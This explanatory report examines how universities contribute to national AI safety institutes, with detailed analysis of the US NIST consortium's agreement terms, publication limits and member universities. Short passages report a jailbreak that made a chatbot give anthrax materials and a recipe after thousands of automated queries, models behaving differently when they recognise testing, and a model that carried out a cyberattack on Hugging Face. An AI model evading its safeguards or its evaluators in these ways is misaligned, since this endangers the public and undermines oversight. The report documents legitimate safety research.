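# Universities in National AI Safety Efforts: What Academic Research Centres Contribute and on What Terms

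## Why governments turn to universities for AI safety work

A national AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems, studies their risks and advises its government on them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and at least seven other countries have followed. Few can do the work alone, so they turn to universities for researchers, experiments, legal analysis, security expertise and help drafting rules. The partner is often a university research centre, which has its own staff and funding and may combine several disciplines, such as computing, law and security.

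### What a national AI safety institute does

The institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. They also do red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail or cause harm.

A New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026 describes a red-teaming session at Britain's AI Security Institute. Four specialists asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax in various ways. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe. The institute's red team also broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The team gives such results to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

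The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the science department, with over 100 technical staff. Its stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its researchers measure what models can do, and found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours. They also study whether models recognise that they are being tested and behave differently as a result.

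The American counterpart sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that specialises in measurement science, the study of how to measure something reliably. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks, which overlap with the British ones on cyber, biological and chemical risks. The center also assesses the AI systems of America's adversaries, including the chance of hidden backdoors, and represents US interests abroad against what NIST calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation".

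### From Bletchley to the new names

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that the pace of development had surprised even them. That November he announced the institute at the Bletchley Park summit, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI. The Biden administration announced an American institute the same month.

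According to The Indian Express, Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have since formed similar bodies. Several of the institutes also test models jointly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, 2026).

The two founding institutes both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and research. A few days earlier, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had said that companies wanted somewhere to have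 their models checked for safety, and that the government would do this without regulating. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him as promising to "enhance the voluntary models".

President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. By 12 October 2026 the American center had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change seems to be mostly in name, since NIST's task list for the center closely follows the 2025 wording with the new term substituted.

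In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, though testing and research continued, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Under the center's newest name, NIST has since issued guidance on preparing for incidents in training and evaluation, so the halt does not seem to cover everything the center writes.

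### Money, staff and authority

The British institute is the larger of the two founders, with an annual budget about nine times the American center's, but the most quoted comparison exaggerates the gap. The Indian Express set £360 million of government money (about $480 million) for the British institute against about $10 million for the American center in 2026, a ratio of nearly fifty to one. Only the $10 million is a single year's money. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, gives the British institute £240 million from the government in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million, or some $88 million at the same exchange rate.

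Other estimates of the yearly gap are a little lower. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The British budget seems to be between six and nine times the American one, and the gap may soon widen. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the British institute an additional £120 million, though the increase in its yearly budget depends on how many years the money must cover.

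American funding has stayed flat by comparison. The center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That amount is a maximum, since the explanatory statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ allows "up to" $10 million. The same statement directs at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement science, so the agency as a whole can spend more on AI than the center's budget suggests. A House bill would give the center $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly how much it would require.

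Pay affects whom governments can hire. The British institute pays staff below senior level up to £145,000 a year, and many of its people turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told Congress that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted an organisation that could recruit people for "tours of duty", a phrase that staff in London also use. These temporary roles suit academics, who can often take leave and return to a permanent post.

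The shortage of technical capacity extends well beyond these two countries. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led an assessment of 24 countries, based on public information up to August 2026, which found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety and evaluation. Governments have found it easier to set up offices than to staff them with people who can test frontier models. The assessment credits academia with supplying evaluation methods and evidence on risk, though both leaders hold university posts and so have an interest in that conclusion. They also warn against treating their sample as a ranking.

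The British and American AI safety bodies also lack authority. The British institute has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell its researchers how they train and build their leading models. Transformer notes that nobody in the US federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the American center. An institute in this position has to rely on persuasion, and it is more persuasive if outsiders can check its evidence and believe that it reached its findings without pressure. A university partner may help with both.

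### What universities can offer besides technical research

Much of the expertise an institute needs is in fields other than computer science, including law. Testing a company's model under a voluntary agreement raises questions of contract, liability and confidentiality, and decisions about a model can quickly become legal ones. In 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the center was only marginally involved in the decision. Law faculties can examine such powers without having to defend the government's use of them.

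Some risks can be detected only in experiments on people. To learn whether a chatbot can change political opinions, researchers must recruit participants, randomly assign them to talk to the chatbot or not, and compare the two groups' views. Britain's institute has published research of this kind in *Science*. Universities have long experience with such studies and standing ethics committees to review them. Without universities, a young government office would have to build both.

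Universities also contribute security skills. Their security laboratories teach and practise running dangerous tests inside controlled computer systems, limiting who can see the results, and reporting flaws to the people who can fix them before making them public. The need for these skills became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that provides machine-learning tools. However, a campus open to visitors and short-term students is not inherently secure.

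Universities also train people the institutes later hire. The AI Security Institute advertises that its staff include people from the University of Oxford, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the leader of its red team joined after Harvard. Universities can also bring officials together outside any ministry. Olivia Shen, who runs a technology programme at a think tank at the University of Sydney, helped to organise a visit to Australia by Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer. The visit gave Australian leaders a close look at a working example. Australia opened its own AI security centre the following year, though one visit hardly explains that decision.

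The last asset is a reputation for independence, which events in Washington have made more valuable. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that staff at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry. Others expect that closeness to the president will bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for a planned transfer of three senior staff. Whichever side is right, a doubtful public will find results more credible if they come from researchers who work for neither the White House nor an AI company. This holds only to the extent that the researchers are independent of both, and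 a university that relies on government grants or company donations will face questions about its own independence.

### The roles a university can take

A university can join a consortium, a group of organisations that work with a government body under common written terms. According to MeriTalk, members of the American consortium, which NIST renamed the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026, contribute expertise, products, data or models. A university can also accept a public grant for a particular project and carry out the work with its own staff. It can host the national institute, so that part of the university does the job that a government office does elsewhere. It can second staff to a government body, which means they move there temporarily and keep a post to return to. Its academics can write the codes and expert reports that officials and legislators rely on. A university can also be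 an outside critic, which has no agreement with the government and tests AI companies' systems or questions public policy on its own account.

One university may fill several of these roles at once, on different terms for each. For example, a law professor can help draft a code while a colleague in computing holds a grant from the body that will apply it.

### Academic norms that can clash with government work

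Four university practices cause most of the friction in these arrangements: open publication, free choice of research question, hiring regardless of nationality, and freedom to criticise the sponsor. UNESCO's 1997 Recommendation concerning the Status of Higher-Education Teaching Personnel is an authoritative statement of the principles behind them. It is not legally binding on governments, but it sets out the rights that academics in most systems claim.

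Scientists publish openly because other researchers can test only the claims they can read. The UNESCO recommendation accordingly treats the freedom to publish results as part of academic freedom. Government testers, however, often have good reason not to publish. A working method for extracting anthrax instructions from a chatbot would help an attacker, and the New York Times agreed to withhold the name of the chatbot that produced them. The British institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies.

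The argument is usually about who can withhold research, and for how long. Many agreements settle this through prepublication review, which gives a partner the right to see, delay or object to research before publication. Security researchers already commonly delay publication for a fixed period while a company repairs a flaw. An open-ended veto is much harder to accept, because readers would see only the results that the sponsor was willing to release.

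Academics' freedom to choose their research questions rests on the recommendation's principle that they may carry out research without interference. Defenders of this freedom usually argue that nobody can know in advance which lines of enquiry will matter. An institute, by contrast, has a list of risks and is expected to give a minister answers about them. It can steer a department without forbidding anything. If it provides money and access to models only for work on cyberattacks and bioweapons, researchers will drift towards those subjects, and those concerned about other risks will have to find another funder.

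Open hiring follows from the idea that scientific merit does not depend on nationality. The recommendation is that universities appoint people on their qualifications, competence and experience, without discrimination. Secret work conflicts with open hiring because it requires a security clearance, which governments seldom grant to foreigners.

American export-control rules exempt fundamental research that the researchers intend, and are free, to publish. A university that gives a sponsor a veto over publication can lose the exemption, and may then need a licence to show controlled technology to a foreign student in its own laboratory. NIST assigns the center "unclassified" evaluations, which helps with this problem, but partnerships with intelligence agencies do not.

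Freedom to criticise the sponsor has the weakest formal protection. The recommendation defends academics' right to speak about the institution or system in which they work, and tenure, where it exists, protects the jobs of those who do, but neither protects their next grant. A government that dislikes a professor's findings can let the funding lapse without censoring them. If the government's institute also arranges access to companies' models, the professor may lose the means of repeating the experiment.

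## The United States consortium: what a university signs

In the United States, a university can work with the national institute by joining a consortium that NIST runs. Universities made up just over a fifth of the listed members in October 2026. To join, a university signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside organisation do research together. NIST offers members a common template, so a university accepts much the same terms as Microsoft or Lockheed Martin. Membership costs little, but it gives NIST control over what the consortium studies and when members can publish the results.

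### From the first call to the relaunch of 2026

NIST called for consortium members on 2 November 2023, three days after President Biden signed an executive order that gave the agency many AI tasks. NIST's notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), lists 17 areas of expertise that members could offer, including red-teaming, AI fairness, economic analysis and psychometrics (the measurement of mental traits and abilities). Members could also contribute models, data or meeting space. Jacob Taylor, then a senior adviser at NIST, said the agency wanted the new institute to be "highly interactive because the technology is emerging so quickly".

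More than 600 letters of interest arrived by the deadline in mid-January. When Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, launched the consortium on 8 February 2024, NIST had admitted more than 200 organisations, and it later admitted others from the same pool. *AI Innovation Lab*, by the agency's chief AI adviser (Tabassi, 2024), puts the membership at over 280 by June. Members worked in five groups, on risk management for generative AI, synthetic content (text, images and sound made by AI), capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. The groups existed to help NIST carry out Biden's order, which required it, among other things, to publish guidelines on red-teaming and a report on authenticating synthetic content.

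This left the consortium exposed when the government changed. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, reported that by April Trump's directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to affect NIST's scientists and their outside partners. NIST had expected to take new applications that year, but its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), last updated in June 2025, still stated that the consortium was not open to new letters.

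The new administration did not abolish the consortium. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended using the group to develop a measurement science that would promote the development of AI. Little more came out until 29 May 2026, when NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. NIST said that the group would continue some of its earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, which includes promoting the use of American AI. Six task groups replaced the original five:

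- The testing group writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST then passes to the private-sector bodies that set them.
- The annotation group develops tools for a NIST programme that assesses the risks and impacts of AI.
- The evaluation group looks for gaps and open questions in the science of testing AI systems.
- The group on bias and the limits of generative AI works with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services.
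- The documentation group writes standard templates for describing datasets, models and tests.
- The chemical and biological security group, which NIST is restarting from the old consortium, shares methods for evaluating those risks.

The agenda therefore still includes risk, although some of the work on it now has a different purpose. The group with "bias" in its name will work on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, so that intelligence analysts can use large language models with confidence. It may have little relevant work for scholars who study discrimination in hiring or lending.

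The list of expertise that NIST wants has changed more clearly. By October 2026, NIST had dropped seven of the original 17 areas: AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, AI fairness, red-teaming, human-AI teaming and socio-technical methods. It had added one, security vulnerabilities. The list also uses "super intelligence" throughout because of Trump's order on terminology, but that order did not require NIST to stop asking for experts on fairness. The order leaves existing contracts unchanged unless an agency modifies them, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*.

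Governance, explainability and economic analysis remain on the list, so a law or policy faculty can still qualify. A university that specialises in the social effects of AI would now have to describe its work in other terms.

### The terms of the 2023 agreement

NIST posted a copy of the consortium CRADA for applicants to read before signing. The rest of this section is based on the December 2023 version. Members later received amendments to it.

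Clause 3.3 bars NIST from funding members, and clause 3.5 charges them $1,000 a year. The ban on funding is normal for CRADAs, because federal law allows a government laboratory to contribute staff, equipment and facilities but not to pay its partner. The fee is trivial compared with what a university spends on its researchers' time, which it must cover from other grants or its own budget. A wealthy university can do this more easily than a small college.

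In return, the university's researchers can work with NIST's scientists and with engineers from the companies that build frontier models, and they can influence a standard while it is still a draft. This access may be very useful to an academic who wants to change how industry tests its products, but less so to one who needs money to pay a postdoctoral researcher.

Clauses 3.6 and 3.7 give NIST final authority over the consortium's work, so members can propose and argue but cannot outvote the agency. NIST now warns applicants that activities may change with "current NIST and U.S. Government priorities". The five original groups, for example, have been replaced, and a centre that joined in 2024 to work on synthetic content would find no group with that name in 2026.

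Clause 4.5 is probably the hardest for academics to accept. It requires members to hold back their results until NIST has published the collective results, which members have 30 days to review beforehand. The review period is not unusual, since American universities often let a sponsor see a paper one to three months before publication. But the hold has no fixed end date, so although a university does not face a veto on any particular finding, it cannot tell a doctoral student when a chapter can be published.

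A reasonable argument for the hold is that when several laboratories each test part of a method, a member that publishes first could reveal the others' data or draw a conclusion that the combined results do not support. Large scientific collaborations often agree to publish together for the same reason, but their scientists usually decide among themselves when the results are ready, whereas NIST makes the final decision in the consortium.

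Clause 4.6 excludes national-security testing from the consortium's work. This removes one source of secrecy, because a university can join without preparing its staff for classified research. It also keeps academics out of some of the tests that matter most to the national institute, such as whether a model can help someone make weapons. Since the 2026 relaunch, universities may be able to join such work separately. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a brief summary of the official notice, reports that NIST may run national-security research in separate groups, choose their participants at its sole discretion and impose extra security requirements. A university would need to read those requirements before assuming that its ordinary membership covered the work.

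Under clause 5.1, members give the inventions from consortium research to the public. Many other CRADAs offer the outside partner an option on an exclusive licence. Universities are used to patenting what their staff invent, and by signing they give up any income from patents on this research. The clause suits the consortium's purpose, because a test that one member owned would make a poor national standard. It also stops a company from patenting a jointly developed method and charging universities to use it.

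Clause 6.2 lets a member withdraw on 30 days' notice. Under clause 6.1, if NIST revises the terms, a member must sign the new version or lose its membership. Leaving may be hard for a university if its researchers have spent a year on a shared project and NIST has not yet published the results.

Clause 7.6 extends the duty to obey export controls to members' foreign staff. In practice, a university has to know who is working on a project, what their nationalities are and whether the material they handle is export-controlled.

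NIST requires each member to name every participant in its CRADA, according to the July 2026 *AI Consortium FAQs*. This includes people who help only briefly or informally, and those who assist with the research without dealing with NIST or the other members. To add someone, the university requests an amendment, and the new participant cannot take part until NIST has returned the completed document.

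### An invented example: a red-teaming study

Suppose a law-and-computing centre at an American university wants to test chatbots that give legal advice to tenants. Its computer scientists will try to trick the chatbots into revealing what other tenants have told them. Its lawyers will then decide which of these disclosures would break privacy law. The example is invented, but the terms come from the 2023 agreement and NIST's 2026 guidance.

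The centre's director cannot join the consortium personally, because NIST admits only organisations that are legal entities. The university applies, and after NIST has vetted it, an official with the power to bind the university signs the CRADA. The document lists two professors, a research fellow, four students and a principal investigator, who is NIST's main contact for the research. One of the students only labels transcripts and will never speak to anyone at NIST, but the university has to name her too. When she graduates in June, her replacement cannot start until NIST completes an amendment. This could cause more trouble than the fee or the patent clause for a project that depends on students who change every term.

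The team finishes its tests in March and hands the results to the task group on evaluation methods. NIST combines them with work from other members and circulates the collective results in September. Members spend 30 days reviewing them, and NIST publishes in November. The centre cannot publish its own paper until then, eight months after it finished the tests. If NIST changed its priorities and shelved the project, the wait could be much longer.

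The centre could avoid the hold by running the study independently, publishing it in April and then bringing the published method to the task group. The hold applies to the consortium's research, and joining does not seem to give NIST any claim over a member's other work. However, the centre would have to do the study without help from NIST or the companies in the group. A university that expects a result to be urgent, or embarrassing to the government, would do better to work independently from the start.

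Suppose NIST changes the terms in May, while the task group has the results, and the university's lawyers dislike a new clause. They can ask NIST about it, but under clause 6.1 the university must eventually sign or end its membership. Before it chooses, the lawyers should check whether the hold on publication would continue after the university left. If it did, the centre would lose its place in the group by leaving and still not regain the right to publish.

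### How a delay can affect export control

Clause 7.6 applies because one of the centre's students is a citizen of another country. The Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules on technology with both civilian and military uses, require a licence to show controlled technology to a foreign student because they treat this as an export to the student's country.

Universities can usually rely on the exclusion for fundamental research, which covers work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor briefly delays a paper to protect a patent or checks it for confidential information the sponsor supplied. If the researchers accept other restrictions on publication, the exclusion generally does not cover the results until those restrictions end.

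NIST's hold does not fit either of the permitted reasons well. It is unlikely to be meant to protect patents, because members give their inventions to the public, and it lasts longer than a check for confidential information would. However, the regulations define fundamental research as work free of restrictions accepted "for proprietary or national security reasons", and the hold does not obviously serve either purpose, so a university could argue that its work still qualifies. A cautious compliance office would probably assume that the exclusion is suspended until NIST publishes the results.

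The question may never arise for most consortium work, because losing the exclusion does not make material controlled. Transcripts of conversations with a public chatbot are unlikely to need a licence, so the foreign student could work on the invented study with or without the exclusion. That would change if a company lent the centre an unreleased model under export control, because the exclusion covers the results of research and not the controlled technology that researchers bring into it. Such a loan seems more plausible since the government decided in 2026 to control two of Anthropic's models.

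The legal risk is therefore narrower than the phrase "publication restriction" might suggest, but it falls on those least able to avoid it. A professor can wait for NIST or move to another project, while a foreign doctoral student on a three-year visa may lose the project altogether if a university decides a licence is too much trouble to apply for.

### The 2026 limits on what members can say

Clause 6.1 began to matter in practice when NIST relaunched the consortium. In a May 2026 press release, the agency told existing members that they "must sign an amendment". In the official notice, NIST (2026) said only that they "may be asked to" do so. The difference matters little to a member that has received an amendment, because the 2023 agreement already obliges it to sign or leave. By the end of July, NIST had sent drafts to all the original members whose agreements were still active.

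The amendment limits what members can say in public about the consortium to one approved statement. In it, the member says it is collaborating with NIST to establish a new measurement science for the "innovative and secure development and use of AI". The member also says that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product or service, and refers readers to the two official notices. NIST tells members that "any further public statements should not be made" and that it will take "appropriate action" against those who make them. Members may share news about the consortium on social media only if NIST published it first.

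A member that plans to publish an "external piece", such as an op-ed, must send NIST the draft, which the agency's staff and its public affairs office then "review and clear". NIST does not define the term. The question about external pieces follows two others about publicity for the consortium, so it probably covers only articles about the consortium or the member's part in it. A professor at a member university can presumably still write about tenants' privacy, or publish her own experiments on chatbots, without asking NIST.

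NIST has quoted only this passage in its public guidance, so the rest of the amended agreement may narrow the limit or add to it. It is unclear how far the limit binds individual academics. The university signs the contract but does not normally control what its professors write in newspapers. If a professor criticised the consortium without clearance, NIST might try to hold the university responsible, remove the professor from the project or do nothing.

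The difficult cases involve academics who write about the consortium from inside knowledge. A member of a task group might think that a draft standard is too weak to catch dangerous behaviour. She would normally say so in an article, and readers would take her more seriously because she had worked on the draft. Under the new terms, she seems to need clearance from the agency she is criticising. She could leave the consortium first, but then she would lose her influence on the draft.

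NIST probably set the limit because a company that advertises its membership may give customers the impression that the government has tested its product, which the approved statement denies. The concern predates the relaunch and is not confined to AI. NIST's similar template for consortia at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence also states that the agency does not evaluate commercial products under the agreement.

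Using the same template for every member saves NIST from negotiating separately with hundreds of them. Separate negotiations would require a large legal staff, and each special concession would give other members a reason to ask for one. Common rules on inventions and publication also let members share work without first checking what everyone else has signed. A small college gets the same formal terms as the largest technology company, which it would be unlikely to win by bargaining alone.

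But these arguments support having common terms more than they support these particular terms. Universities seldom sell AI products, so they are less likely than software companies to advertise a false endorsement. NIST could forbid members to claim its endorsement and still leave them free to describe and criticise the consortium's work. Requiring clearance for op-eds goes well beyond what is needed to prevent misleading advertisements.

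Public objections to the terms from member universities are difficult to find, and so are public endorsements. Their silence is weak evidence of consent, since a member that complained openly about the consortium could breach the limit. Some universities may also see no problem, because the approved statement is roughly what they would put in a press release anyway.

### Which universities are members

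NIST's first list of consortium members, published in February 2024, included 36 universities and colleges, counting each institution once. The list last updated on 20 October 2026 included 41. Twenty-eight of the original 36 were still on it, some under a different name. George Mason University, for example, now appears through its research foundation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is listed in place of its Lincoln Laboratory.

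| On one list only | Universities and colleges |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | American University; Atlanta University Center Consortium; New York University; Princeton; Scripps College; Stanford; University of Pittsburgh; University of Southern California |
| October 2026 | George Washington; Northeastern; Queen Mary University of London; University of California, Berkeley; University of Genoa; University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign; University of Mississippi; University of North Carolina, Charlotte; University of Pennsylvania; University of South Dakota; University of Texas at Austin; University of Virginia; Virginia Tech |

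Stanford's absence is perhaps the most noticeable, because three of its centres joined together in 2024: the Institute for Human-Centered AI, the Center for Research on Foundation Models, and the Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab. NIST gives no reason for this or any other departure. A university may have objected to the terms, lost the member of staff who ran the project or failed to return a form. The two lists are not evidence that the change in government caused the departures.

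They also don't show when the new universities joined. The consortium grew by about 90 members during 2024, so some of the 13 new universities may have joined under the Biden administration and stayed. Foreign universities can join, as Queen Mary and Genoa have, and NIST now openly encourages them to. A foreign member would still sign an American contract and accept American export controls.

University membership has held up better than membership as a whole. The consortium had more than 290 members in December 2024 and has about 187 on the latest list, excluding duplicates, a fall of over a third. Part of the fall may predate the relaunch, because NIST sent its amendments only to members with active agreements, which suggests that some agreements had already lapsed. The latest list includes several large defence and aerospace companies that were not among the first members, such as Boeing,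 Lockheed Martin and RTX. Queer in AI and the National Fair Housing Alliance remain members, so the new emphasis has not driven out every group concerned with fairness.

### What the consortium has produced

The fullest public account of the consortium's work is NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, which covers the consortium's first in-person meeting, at the University of Maryland in early December 2024. It describes three pieces of work that members presented. The first was a template for organisations to report voluntarily how they manage the risks of generative AI. The second dealt with the misuse of AI for chemical and biological weapons, and covered how to assess what a model can do, anticipate what an attacker would try and design the tests. The third examined safeguards against the misuse of models that companies offer as an online service.

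These subjects are useful, and an organisation could use at least the template. But NIST reported the topics without the supporting data and did not say which members had done what, so readers cannot tell from its account whether universities led the research, checked it or mainly attended the meetings.

FedScoop also complained in 2026, in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, that it had been unclear what the consortium was doing because NIST had not shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is slightly too harsh, because there is a public report on the Maryland meeting. But that report is short and covers only one meeting, which is little public information for a group of nearly 300 organisations.

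NIST's 2023 notice said that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", and its guidance still said so in June 2025. The current invitation to join omits those three words but keeps the rest of the sentence, about providing a hub for interested parties. NIST now offers members the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes. Together with the limits on public statements, these changes make outsiders more dependent on what NIST decides to publish.

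Work was due to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, but NIST does not appear to have announced whether it did. The agency was still updating the consortium's member list and application form on 20 October, so the consortium still exists and is recruiting, but neither page shows any research under way. The zero drafts may be the first clear evidence of it, because NIST has to give them to outside standards bodies for the process to work.

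## Four American university groups: law, security, measurement and policy

Universities receive no money for joining the consortium, but NIST and other federal agencies pay academics directly through research grants and long contracts. Four universities on the consortium's list have groups that combine several disciplines. The University of Maryland leads an institute for law and computing, Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh works on measurement and security, the University at Albany in New York has a red-teaming centre, and Georgetown University in Washington has a policy centre. Federal agencies already depend on some of Carnegie Mellon's security work. There is little public evidence about Albany beyond an announcement that it had joined the consortium.

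### Law and computing in Maryland

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS) began in May 2023 with $20 million from NIST and the National Science Foundation. The University of Maryland runs it with George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell. Maryland said the institute would bring machine learning specialists together with social scientists, legal scholars, educators and policy experts (University of Maryland, 2023). TRAILS made its fourth round of small research grants in August 2026 (Ventsias, 2026, *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition for Trustworthy AI Research*).

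A study of image generators shows why such an institute might want both lawyers and computer scientists. In *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024) asked whether these systems copy artists' styles. Six of the seven researchers were computer scientists at Maryland, and the other, Robert Brauneis, was a legal scholar at George Washington. Both universities are part of the institute, but that does not establish that its award paid for the study.

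The team built two tools, one for each way that American courts compare works. Courts decide whether one work infringes another partly by asking if the two are "substantially similar". An analytic comparison breaks each work into elements that an expert can name, such as composition or brushwork. A holistic comparison considers the overall look and feel.

They first collected about 91,000 paintings by 372 artists, with at least 100 by each. For the holistic comparison, they trained a neural network on most of the paintings and tested whether it could identify the artist of the rest. It correctly identified the artist of 72.8% of individual paintings. When the team took a majority vote across each artist's remaining paintings, it identified 89.3% of the artists. This is good evidence that most of these artists have a recognisable style, but the network doesn't give reasons for its answers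 that a jury could consider.

The analytic tool labels each painting with plain descriptions, such as "broad brushwork" or "simple colors", and searches for combinations of labels that occur in only one artist's work. If the same combination appears in a set of generated images, a lawyer can name the shared features and point to the pictures that have them. Working this way makes the tool less accurate, and its first choice of artist was correct only 61.6% of the time.

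Moayeri and colleagues then asked three image generators for pictures in the style of each artist, and found a high risk of copying for about 20% of the artists. Earlier studies had compared images one pair at a time and found few near-duplicates. The team also found few when they asked a generator for 1,500 of Van Gogh's paintings by title, but his style kept appearing in pictures that matched none of his works.

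The 20% is not a count of infringements, because the paper applies the courts' tests to artists' styles, and American copyright law protects works but does not yet protect styles. A defendant's lawyer could also challenge the analytic tool, because a combination of features that is unique among the 372 artists in the collection may be common among the thousands outside it. No federal agency appears to have used the tool, and the generators it tested are now old.

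TRAILS may have more practical influence through its newer projects. In one of the five it funded in 2026, researchers will study how local governments in Maryland and Washington put general principles about AI into practice, and will write guidance for other cities and counties. Its agenda has also survived the change of government better than expected. NIST no longer asks consortium members for expertise in AI fairness or trustworthy AI, but TRAILS still has "trustworthy" in its name, and another of its new projects will teach public health students about fairness.

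### A measurement centre at Carnegie Mellon

In September 2024 NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon $6 million for a joint centre, the AI Measurement Science and Engineering Cooperative Research Center (AIMSEC), to study how to test AI systems. The grant came from NIST's measurement science programme, and AIMSEC supports the agency's AI Innovation Lab, which does basic research on measurement and writes guidelines. AIMSEC's faculty include specialists in computer security, language technology and risk assessment. Its research director, Ramayya Krishnan, was dean of the university's college of information systems and public policy when Carnegie Mellon joined the consortium.

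The centre's clearest product for NIST is a method for writing test scenarios. A scenario describes who will use an AI system, for what purpose and with what possible consequences. Two laboratories that test the same model in different scenarios may get scores that are not meaningfully comparable. Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, tried to make scenario writing open and repeatable, starting with financial services.

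The researchers gave experts from the industry a worksheet with six headings: system use, sector, users, intended outcomes, likely good and bad effects, and measures of success. The experts described uses such as drafting credit memos, helping call-centre staff and filing reports of suspicious transactions. The researchers then used a language model to expand these descriptions into 107 scenarios in three stages. The model first proposed titles and short descriptions, then added the users, risks and measures for each, and finally wrote a full narrative and a test objective. People reviewed the output at every stage.

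NIST took part in the study as well as receiving the report. Choong and Greene, the first two authors, are NIST employees, and the agency's ethics board approved the study along with the university's. The scenarios are preparation for later tests, and the paper does not show that they improve those tests. It is also hard to know how closely text from a language model resembles daily work in a bank, even after people have checked it.

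AIMSEC's general approach resembles NIST's. *Our Approach* sets out four phases: define the purpose of the system, test the model, red-team it, and try it with real users. NIST (2025) combined the last three in a pilot published in November 2025. The two organisations may have influenced each other, or they may share a view common in the field.

In September 2026 the centre introduced MARS, an open-source environment for testing models. In October, according to AIMSEC, Krishnan and two colleagues proposed a national network of accredited sites that would run security tests for organisations that cannot afford their own.

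The centre has close ties to companies whose products it might test. Zico Kolter, one of its affiliated professors, was on OpenAI's board in 2025, and Microsoft Research helped convene the centre's workshop on evaluating AI agents in October 2026. These ties may give researchers knowledge they could not get otherwise, but readers should know about them when the centre publishes results on either company's models.

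An earlier contribution from the university was more exposed to politics. In February 2024 Carnegie Mellon held a workshop on red-teaming, with panels on research, industry practice, and policy and law. It also wrote a white paper to help NIST with the guidelines that President Biden had ordered, though his order lasted only another eleven months. *CMU Supports NIST Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* described the work as support for national efforts on safe AI.

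### How a reported flaw reaches the people who can fix it

Carnegie Mellon's other group is part of its Software Engineering Institute (SEI), which works mainly for the Defense Department. In August 2023 the SEI started an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) to deal with attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* lists its staff as network engineers, system administrators, AI practitioners and threat researchers, with a leader who can explain technical problems to the people affected. The team works with sponsors in the Defense and Homeland Security departments, according to Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*.

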